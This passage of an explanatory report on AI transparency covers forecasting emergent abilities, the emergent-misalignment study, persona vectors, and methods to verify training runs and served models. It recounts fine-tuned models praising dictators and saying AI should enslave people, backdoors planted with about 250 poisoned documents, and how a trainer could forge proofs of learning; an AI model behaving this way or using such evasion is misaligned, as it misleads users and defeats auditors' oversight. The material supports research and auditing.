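The judgment does not mention published weights, but its reasoning should apply to them too. Weights and code are a complex formula, so a lender could not meet its duty by telling a rejected applicant where to download them. An attribution graph with thousands of connections would probably fail for the same reason. But the lender does not have to wait until researchers can explain the whole network. The hospital could tell the patient with a 50 per cent score that one fewer admission would have lowered it to 38 per cent, and living with family to 27 per cent. It could produce that explanation for any model it can query, whether or not anyone understands how the model works.

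The weights are more useful for checking whether such an explanation is true. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet had given the woman information that conflicted with the phone company's decision, and she could not find out which was right. A court's expert with the weights and her data could recalculate the score, if the company had really used those weights.

If the lender used a language model, someone would have to change one fact in the application and compare the probability of a refusal before and after, because a single reply might differ only through random sampling. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so an applicant might learn that a different phrase in the covering letter would have got the loan approved, which would be both a true explanation of the decision and a good reason to contest it.

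## Anticipating abilities and traits before they appear

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it, and a government might want to know whether next year's models could plan a cyberattack, but neither can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Widder and colleagues' last negative claim is that weights, code and documentation can't show which "emergent" properties to expect. The word covers abilities, such as adding large numbers, and traits, such as hostility towards people.

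### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As models grow, their scores stay close to chance and then climb steeply. On a test of simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the version with 13 billion weights did far better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion weights.

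Experts had already misjudged one such case. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion weights, later scored well above chance.

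The model size at which an ability appears can vary. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it, and later results are consistent with that. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, outperforms an earlier Apertus model with 70 billion. A threshold observed in one family of models is therefore weak evidence of the threshold in another.

### Answers that must be right in full

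Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model has the same chance p of getting each token right, and the researcher accepts only a perfect answer. If the tokens are independent, then

accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

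| Chance of getting each token right | Answers that are fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The model improves and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from row to row, but the share of perfect answers stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers fully right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 per cent of the time, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

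Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of these appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, which give a point only for an exact match or for ranking the correct option highest.

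This is strong evidence that the scoring produced many of the reported jumps, though Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out real ones. In 2024, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested two gradual measures, including the probability of the correct answer, on saved checkpoints. Both still improved abruptly once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

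It is also hard to predict from a smooth curve when a model will become useful. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the probability of the right answer rose while the score stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which the score would rise above chance. People often care about the all-or-nothing measure, since one wrong token can stop a computer program from running.

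In principle, a developer could forecast a model's chance of getting each token right and use it to calculate the chance that a whole answer is right, but small errors in the forecast grow quickly with the answer's length. If the forecast is 95 per cent per token and the model reaches 93, a ten-token answer will be right 48 per cent of the time instead of 60. A hundred-token answer will be right 0.07 per cent of the time instead of 0.6, or about an eighth as often as forecast.

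### Forecasting the training loss

The quantity that developers forecast best is the model's average loss on ordinary text. They use a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the losses of small models. The most common one is

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The developer trains models of several sizes on different amounts of text, finds the values of E, A, a, B and b that fit their losses best, and then enters the N and D of the planned model.

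If a is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If the term adds 0.4 to the loss of a model with 100 million weights, it will add 0.2 at 1 billion and 0.1 at 10 billion. The developer can fit the law to the smaller models and forecast the loss of the largest before training it.

Such laws have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei and colleagues. One likely reason is that the loss is an average over many tokens of every kind. If a model suddenly learned to add three-digit numbers, it would predict a few of those tokens much better, but the average would barely change.

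Fitting the law is hard. The two most influential studies, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, disagreed about how to use additional computing power. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of data, and developers who followed them trained their models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that weights and data should grow at the same rate.

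In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trace much of the trouble to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. For models with 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. When the team tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations, a scaling law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

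Lourie and colleagues' smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics chip, so an outsider could afford to train many of them. The outsider would need the training data and code, because the weights of one finished model give only one point on the scaling curve. Lourie and colleagues still advise against relying on the exact loss that a law fitted to small models predicts for a much larger one, because small errors in the fit compound.

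### From the loss to a test score

Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues cite this finding from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) and rely on it. Someone who knew which test score went with which loss could therefore forecast the score from a forecast of the loss, but that relationship is a guess for losses that no model has reached yet.

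On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model did and still choose wrongly. Suppose the small model gives the right option a probability of 2 per cent and the most tempting wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest going to tokens that aren't among the options. It chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right option 6 per cent, three times as much, as a scaling law might have predicted. But it gives the wrong option 8 per cent, so it chooses that one.

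Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely test results followed computing power in five families of models with published weights. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with computing power above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. To forecast a score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers.

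In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell as the models improved, rose and fell, or showed no clear pattern. Results on the same test could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular trend in another, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

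The 39 per cent figure measures how well a simple curve fits existing results, not how often forecasts about new models succeed, which could be more or less often. Some of the irregular cases may also be due more to the study than to the test. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested were too similar in loss, and a trend appeared once the range of losses was wider.

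Some later methods for dealing with these problems have worked well. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) first predicted a model's loss on the test answers and then converted it into a score. Using small models that needed about 1 per cent as much computing power, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion weights to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. Their errors were larger on tests where scores fluctuated more between checkpoints. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the loss prediction and fits accuracy directly to the computing power used in training. Accuracy followed a predictable trend on several popular tests.

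*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that one test can mix easy and hard questions, which improve at different model sizes. The researchers have each small model answer every question 100 times, group the questions by how the success rate rises with size, and extrapolate each group separately. This should help predict results on questions that small models sometimes get right. It can't do so for questions that every small model fails all 100 times, which are the ones where a new ability would show.

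### What checkpoints and repeated runs add

Forecasters usually compare finished models of different sizes. Checkpoints show how one model changed during training, and published training data can show which text it processed along the way. For the first *OLMo* (2024), the Allen Institute released more than 500 checkpoints, along with tools that show which text the model was trained on at each step.

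Pythia, a set of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, is probably the most thoroughly documented. Each run has 154 checkpoints, 11 from before step 1,000 and one every 1,000 steps from then on. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each, changing only the random seeds for the starting weights and the order of the data.

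The runs were similar in most respects. At every size and with nearly every seed, the models began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their final scores were also close. Only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were of models with 410 million weights, and their training loss suddenly spiked. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models learned to make words agree in gender and developed a strong preference for male words. A person with only the final weights could measure that preference but wouldn't know that it dated from the first 1 per cent of training.

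Individual answers varied much more than average scores. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, they would agree on 25 per cent of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent. Two models with almost the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions.

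The PolyPythias models are all small, and none did better than guessing on the hardest tests, so they can't show whether difficult abilities appear as regularly as basic ones. Olmo 3 is much larger and has checkpoints from every stage of training, but it doesn't include ten complete runs with different seeds, which would cost ten times as much as one.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities that appear less regularly. One is identifying who receives something, such as predicting "Mary" after "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". These abilities appeared abruptly, at training steps that depended on the starting weights, and larger models acquired them earlier and more often. Each appeared together with an attention pattern that the task requires. Copying the learned pattern into an earlier checkpoint let the model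 do the task sooner than it otherwise would have. This experiment requires white-box access to several checkpoints.

If part of the mechanism behind an ability forms before the ability appears, it might serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims to have predicted when abilities would appear in individual training runs of small models by watching for such precursors. In 10 runs where the ability could never develop, one precursor used alone gave a false alarm every time. A stricter rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave none.

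Howe recorded the predictions before the data existed, which makes them more credible. But the preprint has a single author, nobody appears to have repeated the work yet, and it covers only abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand. In the public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, the precursor came before the ability. But the Pythia runs all acquired the ability at the same point in training, so they can't show whether the method would distinguish runs that acquire it early from runs that acquire it late.

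### Seeds that split into two groups

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) and found that some apparent jumps in ability come from chance in training.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each from a different random seed. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, some models did well and others badly, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a similar jump.

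Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four increasing sizes, and a developer trains one model at each size. In 54 per cent of such series, the smaller models will all fail and the larger ones will all succeed. This looks like a threshold, but the size at which it appears depends on luck. In another 39 per cent, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

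Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced the strict score with a gradual one, so the argument about scoring doesn't explain the groups. They also found a real threshold in the number of layers, below which no seed produced a model that could add longer numbers. But this threshold came at a smaller size than the jump most individual runs would show.

Training full-sized language models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team took an open-weight model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output table with random numbers, and retrained it with 80 random seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 5 per cent of the new training text, most of the models couldn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, one that had learned the format and one that hadn't, and above 20 per cent all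 of them learned it. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned it consistently at 10 per cent. But the losses on the training text formed a single group, so a developer couldn't have used an accurate forecast of the loss to predict which models would learn the format. The experiment is suggestive, but retraining a partly randomised model isn't the same as training one from scratch, and it is unknown whether the largest models split in this way.

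In another experiment, the models learned to turn English statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one based on word order. Most of the larger models learned the correct rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences that distinguished the two, while some learned the simpler rule and scored zero.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. Some, for example, praised dictators or said that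 AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

The effect was weaker on a broader set of questions and in most of the other models they tried, so 20 per cent is not a general rate. But the comparison with the original model leaves little doubt that the fine-tuning caused the change. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion weights, fine-tuned on other narrow datasets such as bad medical advice.

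In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this data didn't become misaligned. An auditor who scanned only the code would have found the same flaws in both datasets and could not have told which was dangerous.

The team also trained a version in which the misalignment was a backdoor, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

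Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the results, but it shows only that these researchers did not foresee the effect.

### Predicting a trait from the training data

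A few months later, *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) described a way to get some warning before training. The method requires the model's weights and the planned fine-tuning data.

1. The researcher names a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes some instructions that encourage it and some that discourage it.
2. The model answers the same questions under both. As in steering, the researcher subtracts the average activation for replies without the trait from the average for replies that show it. The difference gives a direction, the persona vector.
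3. For each training example, the researcher measures how far the activations for the example's reply lie along that direction, and does the same for the reply that the model would have given by itself.
4. The average gap between the two is the forecast. A large gap means that training on the data is likely to strengthen the trait.

In a toy version, activations have only two numbers and the persona vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the training reply has the activation (3, 4), its position along the vector is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the model's own reply has the activation (2, 1), its position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Training on the first reply would pull the model 5 − 2 = 3 units towards the trait.

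Chen and colleagues tested three traits, which they call evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), on two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on datasets that included insecure code and wrong medical advice. The further training moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more of that trait the model tended to show, with correlation coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. The gap measured before training also predicted the trait well. In a collection of real conversations, the method found examples that strengthened a trait even after another language model had removed those that visibly displayed it.

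A high correlation means that the method ranks datasets well, but it doesn't give the percentage of harmful answers a developer should expect. Many of the datasets were also deliberately bad to different degrees, which makes them easier to rank than ordinary datasets that differ only slightly. A more basic limitation is that someone has to name the trait first, so a developer who prepared coding examples in 2024 would have needed a reason to check them for evil.

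### What nobody could predict and what nobody tested

Chance limits some of these forecasts. If a model learns a skill with only half of all random seeds, nobody can tell from its size and data alone whether it will learn the skill in the next run. The developer can estimate the odds from repeated small runs, or perhaps watch for precursors once training has begun. This part of the difficulty fits the explanation by Widder and colleagues, although the randomness is in the training rather than the answers. Once training ends, anyone with the weights can test whether the model has the skill.

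Emergent misalignment was also hard to foresee because, before Betley and colleagues, people had little reason to ask a model about ruling the world after training it to write bad code. Anyone with access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service could have found it with one fine-tuning run and a few questions. Developers can reduce this risk by asking the same broad set of questions before and after every stage of training, including questions unrelated to the new data. When a release includes the checkpoints from these stages, outsiders can run the same comparison.

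Even a broad set of questions covers only what people have thought to ask. Wei and colleagues make this point about abilities, since nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can do. When Goworek and colleagues went back to test older models, they found that language models could already identify small networks from their weights in July 2026, but nobody reported the ability until researchers at MIT thought to try it. Older models are easy to test if their weights were published, because anyone can keep a copy. Access to older closed models depends on the company, and when the team tried to include GPT-5.2 in its comparison, OpenAI's service dropped most of the requests before the model answered.

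## Checking that the published files match the training run and the service

The audits described so far assume that the published files match the training run and the online service. But a developer could train a model on text that it leaves out of the published dataset, and a company that offers an open-weight model online could run a cheaper model instead. An auditor who examined only the published files would not notice either problem.

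### Repeating a training run

One way to check a training run is to repeat it. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe retraining the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from scratch at Google, through pretraining and midtraining, with different software and chips. Their model matched the original on measures that use data neither model trained on. This is good evidence that the published recipe works.

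Retraining the model on the published data gives only weak evidence that the Allen Institute published everything it trained on. Because different chips round differently, a second run ends with slightly different weights even if the data is identical. An auditor can't tell whether a difference came from rounding or from a few undisclosed documents. Average test scores can't rule out undisclosed documents either, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a model that otherwise wrote normally.

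A trainer can make checking easier by keeping a log. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. An auditor repeats a few stretches of the run, each from its starting checkpoint, and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint saved at the end of that stretch. This can expose someone who stole a model and invented a training history for it.

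The auditor has to allow for rounding, however, and a dishonest trainer can exploit the allowance. Suppose honest reruns put a weight anywhere within 0.0002 of the recorded value. The trainer could push that weight 0.0001 too high in every stretch and pass every check, because the auditor always starts from a published checkpoint. After 1,000 stretches the weight would be 0.1 too high. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites two studies in which researchers used such errors to forge proofs of learning. The paper proposes that the trainer give the auditor extra information, such as which way it rounded borderline values, to cancel the effect of the hardware.

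Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, starts from similar records but also tests whether the model has memorized its training data. A model predicts text better shortly after training on it, so each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the data logged just before it. This effect would be missing if the trainer had replaced much of that data, but it would remain if the trainer had only added a few undeclared documents, because the model would still have trained on everything in the log. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make this objection to both methods in *OPEN-1B*, arguing that each gives only a probabilistic check and that a backdoor needs very little data.

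### A run that outsiders can replay exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn solve this by removing the allowance for rounding. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that an outsider can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits.

1. Every machine does the arithmetic in one fixed order and rounds at the same points. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 when it rounds only at the end, but to 0.01 when it first rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61. Chips differ in this, so Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes them all round twice. It also turns extremely small numbers into zero everywhere, because Apple's graphics chips do so by default.
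2. The random seed (42) and the list of data files determine a single stream of text in windows of 4,097 tokens. A cluster of any size trains on the same windows in the same order. Adding chips changes only which chip loads which window.
3. The 48 chips in the cluster combine their gradients in a fixed pattern. A single machine can reproduce the result by doing each chip's share in turn and adding the shares in the same pattern.
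4. At every step, the software computes hashes of the data, the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide the next change to the weights. Gensyn published these hashes along with a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and one final hash covers the whole run.
5. The auditor loads a checkpoint, replays a step and compares the result with the published hash. If even one bit is different, the hashes won't match.

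If the trainer had slipped an undeclared document into a step, nobody could reproduce that step's hash from the declared data. But an auditor would discover the mismatch only by replaying that particular step, and the run has 80,957 steps. At the speed the team measured on a machine with eight H100 graphics chips, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 2.4 years for the whole run. A laptop would take far longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps.

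How many steps auditors need to check depends on how the trainer cheated. If the trainer spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, auditors who replayed a random tenth of the run would almost certainly catch at least one. If the trainer packed them all into one step, where they would make up about 7 per cent of the documents, the auditors would miss them nine times out of ten. Donaghy and colleagues give no figure for how many steps outsiders have replayed, but they repeated some steps themselves when they restarted the run after technical problems, and used the hashes to check that the results agreed.

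This kind of repeatability takes a lot of computing time. Training OPEN-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips. Ordinary optimised software ran about five times as fast on the same cluster, or nearly seven times as fast counting the six seconds per step that OPEN-1B spent on hashing. The gap would have been wider if the team had not trained with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to multiply but less precise. OPEN-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the 1-billion-weight Olmo 2 received, and it averages 25.4 on a set of tests where that model scores 31.9.

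Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. It presents RepOps as part of a market in computing power, where buyers need to verify the work of suppliers they don't trust. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the company builds "auditable AI models" and develops for a network that has its own crypto token and uses AI models to settle bets on future events. This interest matters because outsiders can't check everything themselves. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor who replays a step with it depends partly on the company being audited. A separately written program that produced the same hashes would be more convincing.

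### What a verified run leaves open

Even if auditors replayed every step, they would verify only that this procedure, applied to this data, produced these weights. OPEN-1B's data mix contains 332 million documents, which the team took from four public collections and filtered only lightly. If somebody had planted poisoned pages in one of those collections, the replay would reproduce the resulting backdoor. Auditors would know they were searching the right data, but they would still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among the 332 million.

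An audit of this kind does not let people be certain which biases may be present in the model, although Donaghy and colleagues claim it does. People can repeat every calculation in ARC's 432-weight network and still can't fully explain it, and OPEN-1B has nearly four million times as many weights. A person can also read all of a model's fine-tuning data without noticing the preference it passes on, as with Nief and colleagues' lists of numbers.

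The verified run covers only pretraining. A developer who turned OPEN-1B into a chatbot would train it further, and would have to make those stages reproducible too. The final hash also covers only the run that Gensyn published. A developer with enough money could train the same model many times with different seeds and publish only the run it preferred.

### What a service adds to a model

Most people use a model as part of a deployed system, whose instructions, filters and tools also affect the replies. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a problem for scientists. For example, a researcher who finds that a service is good at arithmetic can't tell whether the model does the calculations itself or uses a calculator that the company connected to it.

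A service may also route some requests to a different model. Donaghy and colleagues cite an Anthropic help page on why Claude switched models during a conversation with Fable 5. Or the provider may compress the weights by storing each with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's output probabilities. With four bits, for instance, a weight can take only 16 values before scaling.

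Services also change over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, in which performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the test on those two versions of GPT-3.5, because they are no longer available.

A downloaded copy of a model's published weights doesn't change, so a researcher can rerun an old experiment years later and read the model's probabilities directly. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor would want to know how much probability the model gave its answer, and asking a chatbot how confident it is doesn't reliably reveal that number.

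Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy, because developers can update or withdraw even open-weight models. Researchers should also report their hardware and software. A closed service is good enough for some purposes, such as showing that at least one AI system can do a task.

### Comparing a provider's replies with the published weights

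Many companies run open-weight models for paying customers, and anyone with the weights can test whether a company is serving the genuine model. They send the same prompts to the service and to their own copy, using the same sampling settings, and check whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose the published weights answer "yes" to a question half the time, while a compressed copy does so 60 per cent of the time. With about 200 replies from the service, the auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the compressed copy and a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest provider. If the provider sent only one request in ten to the compressed copy, the share of "yes" answers would rise by one percentage point instead of ten, and the auditor would need about 20,000 replies.

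Longer replies rarely repeat word for word, so the auditor needs a way to measure how similar two replies are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). In simplified form, it calculates

difference = S + R − 2C

where S is the average similarity between two replies from the service, R is the average for two replies from the reference copy, and C is the average for one reply from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If S and R are 0.6 and C is 0.5, the difference is 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the replies into two random groups many times and counts how often the groups differ by as much.

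In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the distribution of replies differed from that of the published weights. A hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting can also cause a difference, so failing the test doesn't necessarily mean a provider is dishonest. A dishonest provider could still pass by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the genuine model. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model because they have no reference copy.

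### Proving which weights produced a reply

A cryptographic proof can show that a single reply came from a particular set of weights, even if the weights are secret. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. It then generates a proof for each request. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, and the check fails if the reply didn't come from those weights.

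Checking a calculation in this way can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C (claimed) | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

Suppose a provider claims that multiplying table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives table C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. An auditor can catch the error without multiplying A by B. The auditor picks two random numbers, such as 1 and 10, multiplies the first entry in each row of B by 1 and the second by 10, and adds the results to get 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Applying A to those gives 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. If the claim were true, reducing the rows of C in the same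 way would give the same pair, but it gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 510 = 553. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. The provider can't prepare for it, because the auditor picks the random numbers after the provider has made its claim.

Real proof systems are much more complicated, partly because they have to hide the weights, but they also depend on random challenges. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a way to prove that two tables were multiplied correctly, in which the work grows with the size of the tables rather than with the number of multiplications. The provider can reuse the part of the proof that concerns the weights.

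These systems have become much faster. The figures for the first two systems below come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Those for the other two come from Anthropic's technical report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to generate a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A model with 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
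| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 8B | 150 seconds per token |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, compressed to 4 bits | About 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens |

The table gives only a rough idea of progress because the models and hardware differ. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so its computation is easier to prove than that of a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

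FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software to process the same text. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on a processor with 24 threads. A provider could reduce the computing time by proving only a sample of its replies, as long as someone else chose the sample after seeing the replies. Proving one reply in a hundred would still nearly double the provider's total computing.

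The greater obstacle is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that few services run. That version uses whole-number arithmetic, always picks the highest-scoring token, and handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when the researchers scored 192 replies produced with ordinary arithmetic, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail the strict check unless it changed how it ran the model. A looser check tolerates some mismatches, but it also gives a similar substitute model a better chance of passing. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own services.

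The proof also applies to the weights that were fingerprinted, which may not be the ones the developer published. In Anthropic's test, the fingerprinted weights were a third party's compressed copy of Meta's model. A customer would need separate evidence that the fingerprint belonged to the model that auditors examined.

A proof system for public weights doesn't need to keep them secret. *Sable* (2026) describes a system for open-weight models in which each proof leaks a little about the weights. If it were used on a closed model, someone could recover the model after about 20,000 proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, is meant to keep the weights secret however many proofs the provider issues. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. With public weights, an auditor can also run the model again.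 Gensyn offers software for this that produces a receipt with each run, which anyone can use to check the result. Rerunning the model avoids the work of producing a cryptographic proof, but the auditor needs hardware that can run the model.

Hardware attestation is another way to avoid that extra computation. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a statement listing the program and files they have loaded. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash of the loaded weights with the hash of the published ones. The processor runs the model as usual, so attestation should add far less computation than a cryptographic proof. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The signed statement would also have to cover the system prompt, the filters and the program that routes requests, since a provider could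 otherwise load the right weights and send the customer's question to another model.

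## How disclosure leads to accountability

Even genuine and complete files lead to accountability only if someone examines them, finds a fault, proves it to other people, and can make whoever is responsible fix it or answer for it. For example, LAION withdrew its dataset only after Thiel had searched it and outside organisations had confirmed part of what he found, a result LAION could not ignore.

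In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. ARC's researchers can see all 432 weights of one small network and still can't fully explain it. Knowing what a dataset contains doesn't give researchers control over it either. Hong and colleagues know that CommonPool contains people's passport numbers, but they cannot delete them from the copies that other people have downloaded.

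### Which audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into four stages: discovering a possible harm, choosing a standard to judge it by, measuring what the system does, and taking the result to people who can act on it. Published weights and data help mostly with the third stage, measurement.

The team reviewed 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. Academics mostly measured and published, and rarely demanded a specific change. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 per cent of the abstracts of product and model audits, and in 9 per cent of those of dataset audits. Counting words is a crude test, but it fits the team's reading of the papers. Some of the cases that did have consequences were:

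| Who acted | What they examined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 80 Million Tiny Images, a public dataset | Its creators withdrew it |
| The *Financial Times* | Microsoft's dataset of celebrity faces | Microsoft discontinued it |
| Foxglove, a non-profit law organisation | The algorithm behind A-level exam grades | The exam regulator, Ofqual, reversed its decision |
| American Civil Liberties Union | An algorithm that cut disability support in Idaho | A court stopped the cuts |
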